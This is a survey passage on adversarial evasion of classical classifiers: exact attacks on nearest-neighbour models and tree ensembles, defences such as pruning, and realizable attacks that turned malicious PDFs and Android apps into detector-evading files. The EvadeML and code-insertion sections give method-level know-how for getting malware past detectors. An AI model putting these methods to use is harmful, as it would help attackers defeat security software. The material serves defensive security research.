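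If a rule requires several features at once, the attacker may have to change all of them, but a short rule needs few changes. The paper's theorem also covers attacks on legitimate inputs, and it implies that a short list can have low error under attack only if one class is much rarer than the other. The argument assumes that the attacker can change any feature. A list whose first rules use features outside the attacker's control could be much harder to evade.

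Many different small trees are often almost equally accurate. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. Hsu and colleagues propose that a defender who detects an attack should switch to another tree from the set, which takes no retraining. The benefit depends on how often the two trees disagree on the attacked inputs:

|error of new tree − error of old tree| ≤ share of attacked inputs on which they disagree

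If an attack makes the old tree misclassify 80% of inputs and the new tree disagrees with the old one on only 30%, the new tree still misclassifies at least 50%.

Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree in each set and tested the other trees on the altered inputs. Trees whose predictions on unaltered data differed most from the best tree's tended to be the most accurate under attack. This test assumes an attacker who has not yet reacted to the switch. An attacker who knows several of the trees could look for one change that evades them all. Hsu and colleagues argue that finding such a change takes a lot of computation and that one may not exist. The computation argument is weak for small trees, because the exact program described earlier handles ensembles of 1,000 trees and would need only one extra constraint for each tree the attacker wants to evade. The argument that no such change may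 exist is stronger, and in their tests switching still helped against attacks on several trees at once.

Disclosing more trees also reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records, then tried to reconstruct the records from up to 200 of the trees. Reconstruction was more accurate when the trees were chosen to differ as much as possible, so using varied trees to resist evasion also makes the training records less private.

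A defender can also switch classifiers without waiting for an attack, for example by choosing them at random for each input. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, do this with classifiers trained on different subsets of the features. They report that an attacker needs more queries to evade the combination, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

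## How nearest-neighbour classifiers are evaded and repaired

Like a tree ensemble, a nearest-neighbour classifier has a score that stays constant within regions of feature space and jumps at their edges. These edges can slant in any direction, whereas the sides of a tree's leaf boxes line up with the feature axes. With k = 1, the regions are built from the cells of a Voronoi diagram, each containing the inputs closer to one training point than to any other. Every input in a cell gets that training point's label, so the attacker has to move the input into a cell with a different label.

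### The distance to another cell

Suppose the training set consists of two points with different labels, a and b, and the input x is closer to a. The decision boundary is the plane midway between a and b, and the L2 distance from x to that plane is

(|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

This is the distance formula for linear classifiers, because the |x|² terms cancel in the numerator and leave a linear score whose weight vector has length 2|a − b|. For a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and x = (1, 1), the squared distances from x to b and a are 10 and 2, so the distance to the boundary is 8/8 = 1. The attacker crosses the boundary by raising the first feature from 1 to just over 2.

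If we add a third training point, c = (4, 1), with the same label as a, the attacker must get closer to b than to either a or c to enter b's cell. The line midway between b and c is at a height of 0.5, so the second feature has to fall to 0.5 while the first rises to 2. The nearest suitable point is the corner (2, 0.5), at a distance of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.

The distances from x to the two lines are 1 and 0.5, and the larger is only a lower bound. Moving x straight towards b gives an upper bound of 1.58, because that path enters b's cell at (2.5, 0.5). Several early attacks searched only along such paths. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the distance found this way can be any number of times larger than the true minimum.

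### An exact attack on one nearest neighbour

With thousands of training points, the closest part of a cell may lie where dozens of planes meet. Computing the whole Voronoi diagram takes time exponential in the number of features. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid this by solving a separate problem for each training point b that has a different label from x:

minimise ½|δ|²

subject to |x + δ − b|² ≤ |x + δ − aᵢ|² for every training point aᵢ with the label of x

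The |x + δ|² terms cancel, so every constraint is linear in δ and each problem is a quadratic program. The shortest δ among all the solutions gives the minimum evasion distance. The attack therefore takes polynomial time, while the same task is NP-hard for tree ensembles. If the change is measured in the L1 or L-infinity norm, the programs become linear.

On MNIST, however, each test digit requires about 54,000 of these programs. Wang, Liu and colleagues skip most of them by using bounds from both sides. Any change that satisfies the constraints of one program is a successful attack, so its length is an upper bound. The dual of each program supplies a lower bound, and the simplest version uses the distance formula for a single plane:

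minimum distance ≥ min over b of [ max over aᵢ of the distance from x to the plane midway between aᵢ and b ]

The search starts with the training points closest to x and stores the smallest successful change found so far. If any midway plane for a later point b is further from x than the size of that change, no change that enters b's cell can be smaller, so the search skips b. A plane counts as distance 0 if x is already on b's side of it. On average, this left 2.5 quadratic programs to solve per digit. Only about 50 of roughly 7,600 constraints affected a typical solution, so a specialised solver could finish quickly.

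These are average L2 distances for 100 correctly classified images, with the total time for all 100:

| Method | MNIST distance | Time | Fashion-MNIST distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single planes | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| First quadratic program only | 1.530 | 44 s | 1.142 | 38 s |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed version | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
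| Straight paths, best of ten | 1.755 | 512 s | 1.413 | 504 s |

The exact search took 8.3 seconds per MNIST digit when it processed one image at a time. An attacker gains little from the exact search, since solving only the first program took about a quarter of the time and gave changes only 1% to 3% larger than the minimum.

The gradient attack in the table replaces the nearest neighbour with a vote of all the training points, in which point xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/c). The attacker can follow the slope of this smoothed score. A small c approximates the original classifier closely but makes the slope vanish. In the two-point example, b's share of the vote at x is 12% with c = 4, but about 10⁻³⁵ with c = 0.1. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a neural network to predict how the neighbours' votes divide, then follows the network's gradient. It reports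 more successful attacks and smaller changes than earlier methods.

Exact distances also allow a fair test of the classifier's robustness. When each pixel could change by 0.1 of its range, the error of 1-nearest neighbour on MNIST rose from 3.4% to 27.1%, while an attack raised the error of a small convolutional network from 1.1% to 81.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, both models' errors rose to nearly 80%. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not claim that nearest neighbour is the better model, because it classifies complex images poorly. The boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained for robustness also did much better on MNIST, even when each pixel could change by three times as much.

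### Why more neighbours make the search harder

With k = 3 and two classes, an attacker needs two of the three nearest neighbours to have the other label. The search must therefore consider which two points those are and which point can be the third. Each set of k training points can have its own cell, which contains the inputs whose k nearest neighbours are those points. A training set of 1,000 points has 1,000 cells for k = 1, each with at most 999 sides. For k = 3, there are about 166 million possible cells, each with up to 2,991 sides, although many may be empty.

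The lower bound extends easily, because one of the original class's points may stay among the three neighbours. For each point b of the other class, the method ignores the furthest midway plane and takes the distance to the second furthest. It then takes the second smallest of these values, since the attacker needs two such points. For upper bounds, Wang, Liu and colleagues choose promising sets of neighbours and solve only their programs. On handwritten 0s and 8s, the two bounds moved apart as k grew:

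| k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

The upper bounds suggest that additional neighbours make evasion harder, but the lower bounds are consistent with no benefit. Better verification could settle this. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) cites a k-nearest-neighbour verifier that Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella published in 2024. The verifier tracks ranges of values, as SAVer does for SVMs.

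### One attack for neighbours and trees

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, noticed that nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles both divide feature space into convex regions with flat sides. Their region-based attack finds the point closest to the input in each region with a different label, then returns the closest of these points. The attack is exact for 1-nearest neighbour and single trees, but large forests and larger values of k have too many regions to search them all.

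For these, an approximate version takes the 50 or 100 closest training points whose label differs from the classifier's label for x, and searches only the regions that contain them. (The paper argues that every such region evades the classifier, but with k above 1 the neighbours can outvote a training point's own label, so an attacker should check the result.)

Yang and colleagues compared the attack with three earlier ones, namely a straight path towards nearby points of the other class, the gradient attack on a smoothed version, and the label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues. These are average L-infinity distances, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

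| Data | k = 1, best earlier attack | k = 1, exact | k = 3, best earlier attack | k = 3, approximate region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.391 | 0.278 |
| Breast cancer | 0.223 | 0.137 | 0.329 | 0.204 |
| Covtype | 0.130 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.097 |
| Half-moons (two features) | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.096 |

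On most of these datasets, the earlier attacks had made 1-nearest neighbour look about twice as hard to evade as it was. Against random forests, the approximate search found smaller changes than the label-only attack on five of nine datasets.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be slow. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) considers that even the approximate version takes too much computation for real datasets with many features, because each program has so many constraints. Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier gradient attack avoids these programs, but the same paper notes that the attack changes inputs more than necessary and can therefore make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

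### What happens as the training set grows

More training data usually makes a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate, but can also make it easier to evade. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied inputs whose true label is uncertain, for instance because the same features occur in both spam and legitimate mail. They proved that if k stays fixed, the minimum evasion distance of such an input shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

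Suppose 10% of the training points around an input belong to the less common class. With k = 3, that class has a 2.8% chance of winning the vote at any given spot. Once the training set is dense enough to contain 200 separate groups of neighbours within the attacker's reach, the chance that at least one gives the wrong label is over 99%. The classifier can still be accurate. With k = 1 and the same 10% everywhere, its accuracy approaches 82%, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier.

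The best possible classifier, called Bayes-optimal, gives each input its more probable label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that k-nearest neighbours becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training points. With so many neighbours, the vote is close to its expected value everywhere, so an attacker can't find small regions where the less probable label wins by chance.

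Without the theorem's constant, 10,000 points with 10 features would require about 960 neighbours, and the 60,000 training images of MNIST about 22,700. Each digit has only about 6,000 images, so most of the votes would come from other digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri called such values too high for practical use and left open whether fewer neighbours would be enough.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, showed that 1-nearest neighbour is robust when every point's label is certain. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), assumes that the classes are more than 2r apart. As the number of training points n grows, k-nearest neighbours then classifies nearly every input correctly under all changes slightly smaller than r, provided that k/n tends to zero, so even k = 1 is enough. Kernel classifiers, which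 weight each training point's vote by distance, do the same if the weights fall quickly enough with distance, as Gaussian weights do.

Some accurate methods lack this property. A histogram classifier divides feature space into boxes and takes a vote in each. Suppose one class fills the range from 0 to 0.25 and the other fills the range from 0.5 to 1. No training points fall in the box between them, so the classifier gives it a default label. If that is the second class's label, an attacker can get 40% of the first class misclassified by changing each point by at most 0.1, however much data the defender collects. In tests on two clean half-moon shapes, the robust accuracy of 1-nearest neighbour approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram classifier's approached 50%.

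In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) later dropped the single radius r, because a radius suited to crowded parts of the data gives less protection than possible elsewhere. They instead required an input to keep its label at every point closer to it than to any region where the other label is more probable. They proved that k-nearest neighbours approaches this goal if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, and that it can fail if k grows no faster than log n. For 10,000 points, log n is about 9, so this condition is much milder than the one from 2018. However, it concerns growth rates, so a defender cannot use it to choose k for a particular dataset.

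### Removing training points

When classes overlap, a defender can separate them with adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues proposed. This method removes the fewest training points needed to leave points with different labels at least 2r apart. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining points.

Suppose three legitimate inputs have the values 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 on a single feature, a malicious input has the value 2.2, and r is 0.15. The malicious input is within 2r = 0.3 of all three, so the method removes it and keeps the legitimate ones. The attacker loses a nearby cell to aim for, but a malicious input at 2.2 will now pass without being modified.

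The method builds a graph that links every two points that are too close and have different labels. The smallest set to remove is the smallest set of points that touches every link. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary and still separates the classes.

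If the pruning, the classifier and the attacker all use the same distance, 1-nearest neighbour resists small changes after pruning. When an input lies at distance t from a remaining training point of its own class, a change smaller than r − t cannot alter its label, because the changed input is still less than r from that point and more than r from every point of the other class.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had proposed a similar method in 2018. It first marks the points whose labels clearly agree with their surroundings, and never removes them. With enough data, it becomes robust where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, but the Bayes-optimal classifier may be a poor target. For example, if the more probable label alternates over distances shorter than r, that classifier has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that always predicts the same label could reach 50%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri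 proved that adversarial pruning followed by k-nearest neighbours approaches the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach for changes of size r.

### What pruning costs

These are Yang and colleagues' results for 1-nearest neighbour with r = 0.3, using exact L-infinity distances:

| Data | Training points kept | Accuracy before and after | Average distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
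| Australian credit | 458 of 490 | 80.5 / 82.0% | 0.151 / 0.249 |
| Breast cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0 / 95.0% | 0.137 / 0.193 |
| Covtype | 1,417 of 2,000 | 72.5 / 68.5% | 0.066 / 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5 / 66.0% | 0.035 / 0.164 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5 / 96.5% | 0.070 / 0.097 |
| Half-moons | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0 / 84.0% | 0.058 / 0.161 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 453 of 662 | 100 / 75.0% | 0.090 / 0.278 |

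Average accuracy over the study's nine datasets fell from 87% to 82%, and more than half of that loss came from Fourclass. The largest gain in distance, on the diabetes records, is less impressive because accuracy there was 66%, about what a classifier would score by giving every record the more common label. Pruning had therefore probably removed most of the rarer class.

A smaller r often gives a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On the half-moons dataset, r = 0.1 raised the average distance to 0.151, nearly as far as r = 0.3 did, and lowered accuracy by only half a point. With r = 0.5, pruning left a useless classifier on three of the nine datasets.

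Adding attacked inputs to the training set, the usual defence for neural networks, made 1-nearest neighbour easier to evade on eight of the nine datasets. Each added point has its own cell, often close to the other class, so the boundary becomes more irregular. Pruning increased the exact distance on all nine. It also helped decision trees, where it did better than the robust splitting of Chen and colleagues on six datasets and worse on three.

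Pruning needs a distance that separates similar inputs from dissimilar ones. With yes/no features, any two different inputs are 1 apart in L-infinity, so the method would find either no conflicts or nothing but conflicts. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues first compressed the images into 25 combined features, so the distances they report for images refer to those features, not to pixels.

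The number of features also limits how much protection pruning can give, because the guarantee of r − t is useful only if a training point lies close to the input. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every feature, it takes at least 25 training points to have one within 0.1 of every input with two features, and nearly 10 million with ten. Real data usually fill much less of the space, but the problem remains.

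Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri saw this pattern when they compared their pruned classifier with ordinary 1-nearest neighbour. The pruned classifier was more accurate at every attack size on the half-moons dataset (2,000 points, two features) and on records of abalone shellfish (500 points, seven features). On MNIST 1s and 7s (2,000 images, 784 pixels each), it was slightly less accurate under small changes and more accurate only under large ones. They used straight-path and gradient attacks because no exact attack existed yet, so the true robust accuracy of all these classifiers may be lower than they measured.

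## Turning feature changes into working files, apps and records

Most of the attacks described so far end with a feature vector, but a spammer has to send an email and a malware author has to send a file that still does its harm. An attacker usually can't calculate the object directly from the vector, because many files can share one vector and some vectors match no file. The search for an object that produces a chosen vector is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

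### What a real object has to satisfy

Some of the restrictions on an attacker concern the features:

- An attacker may be able to add content but not remove it, as in the keyword tests on PDF files.
- Some features are out of the attacker's reach, such as the age of a bank account.
- Features can move together. Adding a page to a PDF also increases the file size.
- Values must stay in range and agree with each other. The items on an invoice have to add up to the total.

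Such rules can increase the minimum evasion distance but never reduce it, because they remove points an attacker could have used. In the two-tree example, an attacker starting from (2, 4) can evade the ensemble by raising x₂ to 5, an L1 distance of 1. If x₁ + x₂ must stay at 6, the attacker also has to lower x₁ to 1, which increases the distance to 2.

Other restrictions concern the object itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, sorts them into four kinds. The attacker needs a set of changes that software can make automatically. The changed object must still do its job, which the attacker can check only by testing. It must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and it must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

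Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the attacker did not intend to alter. If φ(z′) is the feature vector of the changed object z′, then

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where x is the original vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. Suppose an app scores 3 on a linear detector, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −2. The code that contains this feature also brings in two others, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Adding the code lowers the score by only 1.4, so the attacker needs three such additions instead of two.

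Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results that relate attacks on feature vectors to attacks on real objects. First, if the feature rules permit every vector a real change could produce, and no permitted vector evades the classifier, then no real object does either. Second, if the attacker can make every permitted feature change exactly, then a permitted vector that evades the classifier guarantees a real attack. Someone editing the pixels of a digital image can come close to making changes this exactly, but a malware author usually can't.

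### An attack on a public PDF detector

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for malware. Its random forest had 1,000 trees and used 202 features, such as the file size and the number of fonts. The score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". Public documents described 135 of the features. Šrndić and Laskov added content that PDF readers ignore, which let them set 35 of these freely and increase another 33.

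The attacks started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, all but three of which scored 100%. One attack copied as many features as possible from a legitimate file. The other ran the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, including its mimicry term, on a surrogate SVM. Across six combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge, the median score fell to between 28% and 42%. In five of the six, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

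Knowing the features mattered most. An attacker who knew only some of them lowered the median to about 33%, and one who also had the training data and knew the type of classifier lowered it to 28%.

Side effects were large. For one file, the gradient attack produced a target author name length of zero characters and a target file size of −426,760 bytes, but the file that Šrndić and Laskov built had an 11-character author name and was 26,782 bytes. They accepted such discrepancies, and most of their files still scored low.

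PDFrate's designers simulated an attacker who gives the most informative features values typical of legitimate files, and the classifier's accuracy fell sharply. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this drop with feature vectors, but the attack had little effect when they built real files. They could modify only five of the ten features involved, and changing those disturbed others. The designers had defended the classifier by training it on examples of the simulated attack. This worked against that attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against real files that copied a legitimate one.

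### Searching through variants of a file

Anyone who knew to look for the content that Šrndić and Laskov inserted could easily detect it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, changed the structure of the file instead. Their program, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and replaces objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that the variant still makes the same network requests as the original. It starts the next round from the working variants that the classifier scores as least malicious. The attacker needs to see these scores but doesn't need access to the model itself.

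Xu, Qi and Evans tested their attack on a copy of PDFrate and on Hidost, an RBF SVM that checks which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains. Hidost's designers had reported that the strongest imitation attack they could conceive raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu, Qi and Evans reported evading both detectors with all 500 of their starting files. This took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost on one desktop computer.

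Some of the changes were trivial, such as inserting a single page, which got 155 of the files past PDFrate. The classifier had learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malware, because most malicious files in the training data contained no text and therefore no fonts.

The 500 files were a narrow sample. Xu, Qi and Evans selected them from 10,980, keeping those that reliably showed malicious behaviour in their sandbox and that both detectors detected. Each exploited one of two flaws in an old PDF reader.

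The result for Hidost was also too high. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found a bug in EvadeML that made it test the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, EvadeML evaded Hidost with 84 of 100 test files. It evaded a revised version of Hidost, with 961 features, with 98.

Hiding a detector's scores may not protect it. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presents a search that works with more limited feedback. It reports evading PDFrate and Hidost every time and outperforming attacks that use scores.

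### Adding legitimate code to Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the linear SVM of Drebin, the Android detector described earlier, and the version with bounded weights. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their program takes pieces of code from legitimate apps. Each piece contains a feature that lowers the score and everything that code depends on. The program measures the side effects of each piece in advance and discards any that would raise the score overall. It then adds the most useful pieces to the malicious app until the app evades detection. The added code never runs, so the app should behave as before. They checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but could not test every function.

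The data set held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 and the bounded SVM detected 4,108. Excluding apps on which the code-insertion tool crashed, the attack disguised every detected app from each SVM, usually within minutes. This 100% success rate fairly measures how weak the classifiers were, but it overstates the share of apps that an attacker using the same tool could disguise.

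Bounding the weights forced the attacker to add more features, but inserting code that never runs takes almost no effort, and one piece of such code can add many features at once. The number of changed features was therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

### What feature-space robustness is worth

These experiments suggest that measuring robustness on feature vectors can mislead in two ways. The tests can overstate the threat by allowing changes that no real object could undergo, as in the simulated attack on PDFrate. They can also miss real attacks because they limit the size of the change, which excludes large changes that an attacker can make easily.

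The complaints affect some results more than others. A proof that no vector within a given distance evades a classifier remains valid when constraints exclude some of those vectors. But the proof covers only real changes that stay within that distance, and the Android attack was not limited to such changes.

Tong and colleagues tested whether training on feature-space attacks protects against real ones. Their simulated attacker changed one feature at a time to lower the score, with a penalty based on squared L2 distance. They added the resulting vectors to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. For comparison, they trained other copies on real files made by EvadeML. They then ran EvadeML against every detector, starting from 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. These are the shares of files for which it failed:

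| Detector (all RBF SVMs) | Ordinary training | Trained on EvadeML files | Trained on feature-space attacks | The same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hidost | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Revised Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate features, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate features, yes/no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Feature-space training was fully effective with PDFrate's features but clearly less effective with Hidost's. Tong and colleagues made up most of the shortfall by using conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without disabling the malware. For example, a file whose attack depends on a script must keep the object that launches the script. They identified eight conserved features among the 6,087 in the original Hidost and seven among the 961 in the revised version. During training,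 the simulated attacker could change any feature except these.

This probably helps because training against an attacker who can erase any feature makes the detector rely less on all of them, including evidence that real malware cannot remove. Statistical selection does not find the same features. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear SVM to pick eight features, only three were conserved. Many of the most informative features reflect habits that an attacker can easily change, such as leaving out the author's name.

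Using the conserved features alone is not enough. A detector that used only those eight withstood EvadeML completely, but at a false positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of ordinary malware. In another test, Tong and colleagues disguised the relevant keywords so that PDFrate's feature software could not read them. A detector that used only conserved features then missed every file, while the one trained on all the features with the conserved ones held fixed still caught 98%.

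Detectors trained on one real attack generalised badly to others. MalGAN uses a neural network to choose which features to add. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML files caught none of its attacks, while those trained with conserved features caught all of them. Tong and colleagues did not turn the MalGAN vectors into files because they considered adding objects to a PDF easy. Šrndić and Laskov had seen the same weakness when they trained a forest on one attack and tested it with another.

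These results are good evidence that feature-space training can work once it reflects what the malware needs to function. However, they come from a single file format and 100 test files, and the method for finding conserved features handles only yes/no features. At very low false positive rates, feature-space training also lowered the detection of ordinary malware, though less so when the conserved features were held fixed.

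### Loans, payments and network records

The values in a table row must be consistent with each other, even though there is no code to break. For example, a credit applicant can understate a debt but cannot report more overdue loans than total loans. An attack that ignores such rules produces records that a simple validity check would reject.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) tested three neural networks for tabular data on three datasets with rules of this kind. In a later version, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), Simonetto and colleagues combined a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, both of which respect the rules. The combined attack was more effective than earlier attacks across four datasets and five types of neural network. They also report that, on each dataset, it was less effective against at least one network trained on attacked inputs. *TabularBench* (2024)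 uses the same attack to compare network designs and defences, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks.

This work concentrates on neural networks, although banks and security companies often use tree ensembles. A 2026 comparison that includes both leaves out the rules. On the phishing and network intrusion data described earlier, Rajhans and Khawarev also tested a small neural network:

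| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | Average under the most damaging attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Neural network | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Phishing | Boosted trees | 98.1% | 36.2% |
| Network intrusion | Neural network | 77.4% | 69.2% |
| Network intrusion | Boosted trees | 97.4% | 29.9% |

The network was less accurate but seemed harder to evade, though the two models faced different attacks and those on the network were weak. One took a single step along the gradient. The other took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, even when the limit was as high as 0.3. A stronger attack might narrow or remove the difference.

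The attacks changed linked features independently, and could also give a single feature an impossible value. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as taking two or three values each. After scaling, neighbouring values of such a feature are at least one standard deviation apart, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn one valid value into another. This description may not be exact, since one feature they name appears to be a percentage. In the intrusion data, they replaced each network protocol's name with a number, so the attack could move a record part of the way from one protocol to the next. The figures therefore measure how sensitive the models are to small numerical changes, and are much weaker evidence of which model a real intruder would find easier to get past.

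### Attackers outside the laboratory

The tricks that Graham-Cumming collected from real spam show that spammers changed their messages to get past filters. Xu, Qi and Evans found indirect evidence of similar changes to malware. When they rewrote 1,414 malicious PDF files in a standard form, 19 turned out to be duplicates of others, which they took as a clear sign that malware authors had deliberately varied the files to confuse the software that reads them. Varying files this way, like garbling words in spam, requires no knowledge of the classifier's weights.

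Few malware authors in the same collection seem to have been trying to imitate legitimate files. Most had not added a page of text, although doing so would have removed one of the clearest signs of malware. The files are more than a decade old, so they are poor evidence of what attackers do now.

The attack on PDFrate targeted a live service, but researchers carried it out. Rajhans and Khawarev cite Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that much network security research assumes the kind of attacker used in computer vision research, who can change any input value slightly. A network intruder has to send traffic that follows the network's protocols, and may find it easier to try a few variations by hand than to compute the smallest change that works.

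## What this work foresaw and missed about deep networks

The idea of an attacker who changes every input value slightly comes from research on images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, deliberately chosen changes make accurate image networks mislabel pictures. Researchers had by then spent nearly ten years studying how spam filters can be evaded, and they still disagree about how much of the later work on networks was new.

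### Who found what first

Biggio and Roli argue that deep-network researchers rediscovered much of what the security field already knew. Both wrote some of the earlier papers, so they have a stake in the question, but publication dates support their claim about the methods. The closest counterpart to the early work on surrogates is *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016).

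| Idea | Earlier classifiers | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |
| Attacking a surrogate | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 |
| Training against the worst case | Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 |
| Testing with growing budgets | Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Early papers used one budget or the smallest change |

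Two groups developed the gradient attack independently. Biggio and colleagues wanted to get past malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and expected to see a different background or a differently shaped object.

The parallel is looser for training. Biggio and Roli liken training on attacked images to the 2004 filter of Dalvi and colleagues, but that filter added up the probabilities of the originals behind a disguised message. Globerson and Roweis came closer, since they minimised the worst-case loss. Their problem was convex, so a solver could find the best weights directly. A deep network's problem is not, and training has to search for new attacks as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues made this affordable with the fast gradient sign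 method, which takes a single step:

x + e · sign(∇J(x))

Here J is the training loss and e is the limit on each feature's change. For logistic regression, this is exactly the strongest L-infinity attack. The units of a maxout network each output the largest of several linear functions. Training one of these networks on images altered this way reduced its error under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the lower figure covers only the one-step attack used in training.

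*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* describes earlier security work, including that of Dalvi and colleagues, as the study of attacks that manipulate the learning system, and presents its own focus on the robustness of a fixed classifier as new. This misdescribes the work of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer alters messages to get past a trained filter. The paper has a better claim to novelty in asking how robust any classifier in a given family can be, regardless of how it is trained.

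According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that the changes that fooled deep networks were almost invisible. Researchers working on spam had little reason to look for such small changes, because a spammer only had to keep the advert readable and nobody compared it with the original. Around 2006, spammers put their text into images and added visible noise to defeat software that reads text in pictures. The 2013 attack on handwritten digits could change an image by at most the equivalent of turning almost 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label a network gave a photograph by moving each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

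Replacing a network's last stage with an older classifier does not remove this weakness. Biggio and Roli describe a robot's vision system in which a deep network converts images into features and SVMs use those features to classify each image as one of 28 objects. One SVM rejected inputs that lay far from the training examples, but this helped only against small changes to an image. After larger changes, the network gave the altered image almost the same features as a real image of another object, although the altered image still looked nothing like that object to a person.

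### Flat slopes mistaken for resistance

Neural networks seemed hard to evade in the 2013 tests on PDF files, and Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the score. This early diagnosis was right, but other researchers later mistook failed attacks for robustness.

In an example from the same year, Hidost, the PDF detector described earlier, had withstood an imitation attack by its own designers, Šrndić and Laskov. They guessed that its features were "hidden behind a complex nonlinear transformation which is mathematically hard to invert". Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers, and that an attacker does not need to invert the transformation because the gradient shows which features to change.

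Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues still cited it as a strong protection. Biggio and Roli list it among the gradient-masking defences, which hide the model's gradients from the attacker but leave inputs that evade the model close to the original ones. Attackers got round distillation by using a surrogate model.

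A one-feature example shows why attacking a surrogate works. Suppose a detector flags inputs above 1 and its score is 1/(1 + e^(−100(x−1))). At x = 1.5 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a gradient attack hardly moves. A surrogate trained on the detector's labels might learn the gentler score 1/(1 + e^(−4(x−1))), whose slope there is 0.42. Both models have their decision boundary at 1, so an attacker who follows the surrogate's slope to a point below 1 also evades the detector.

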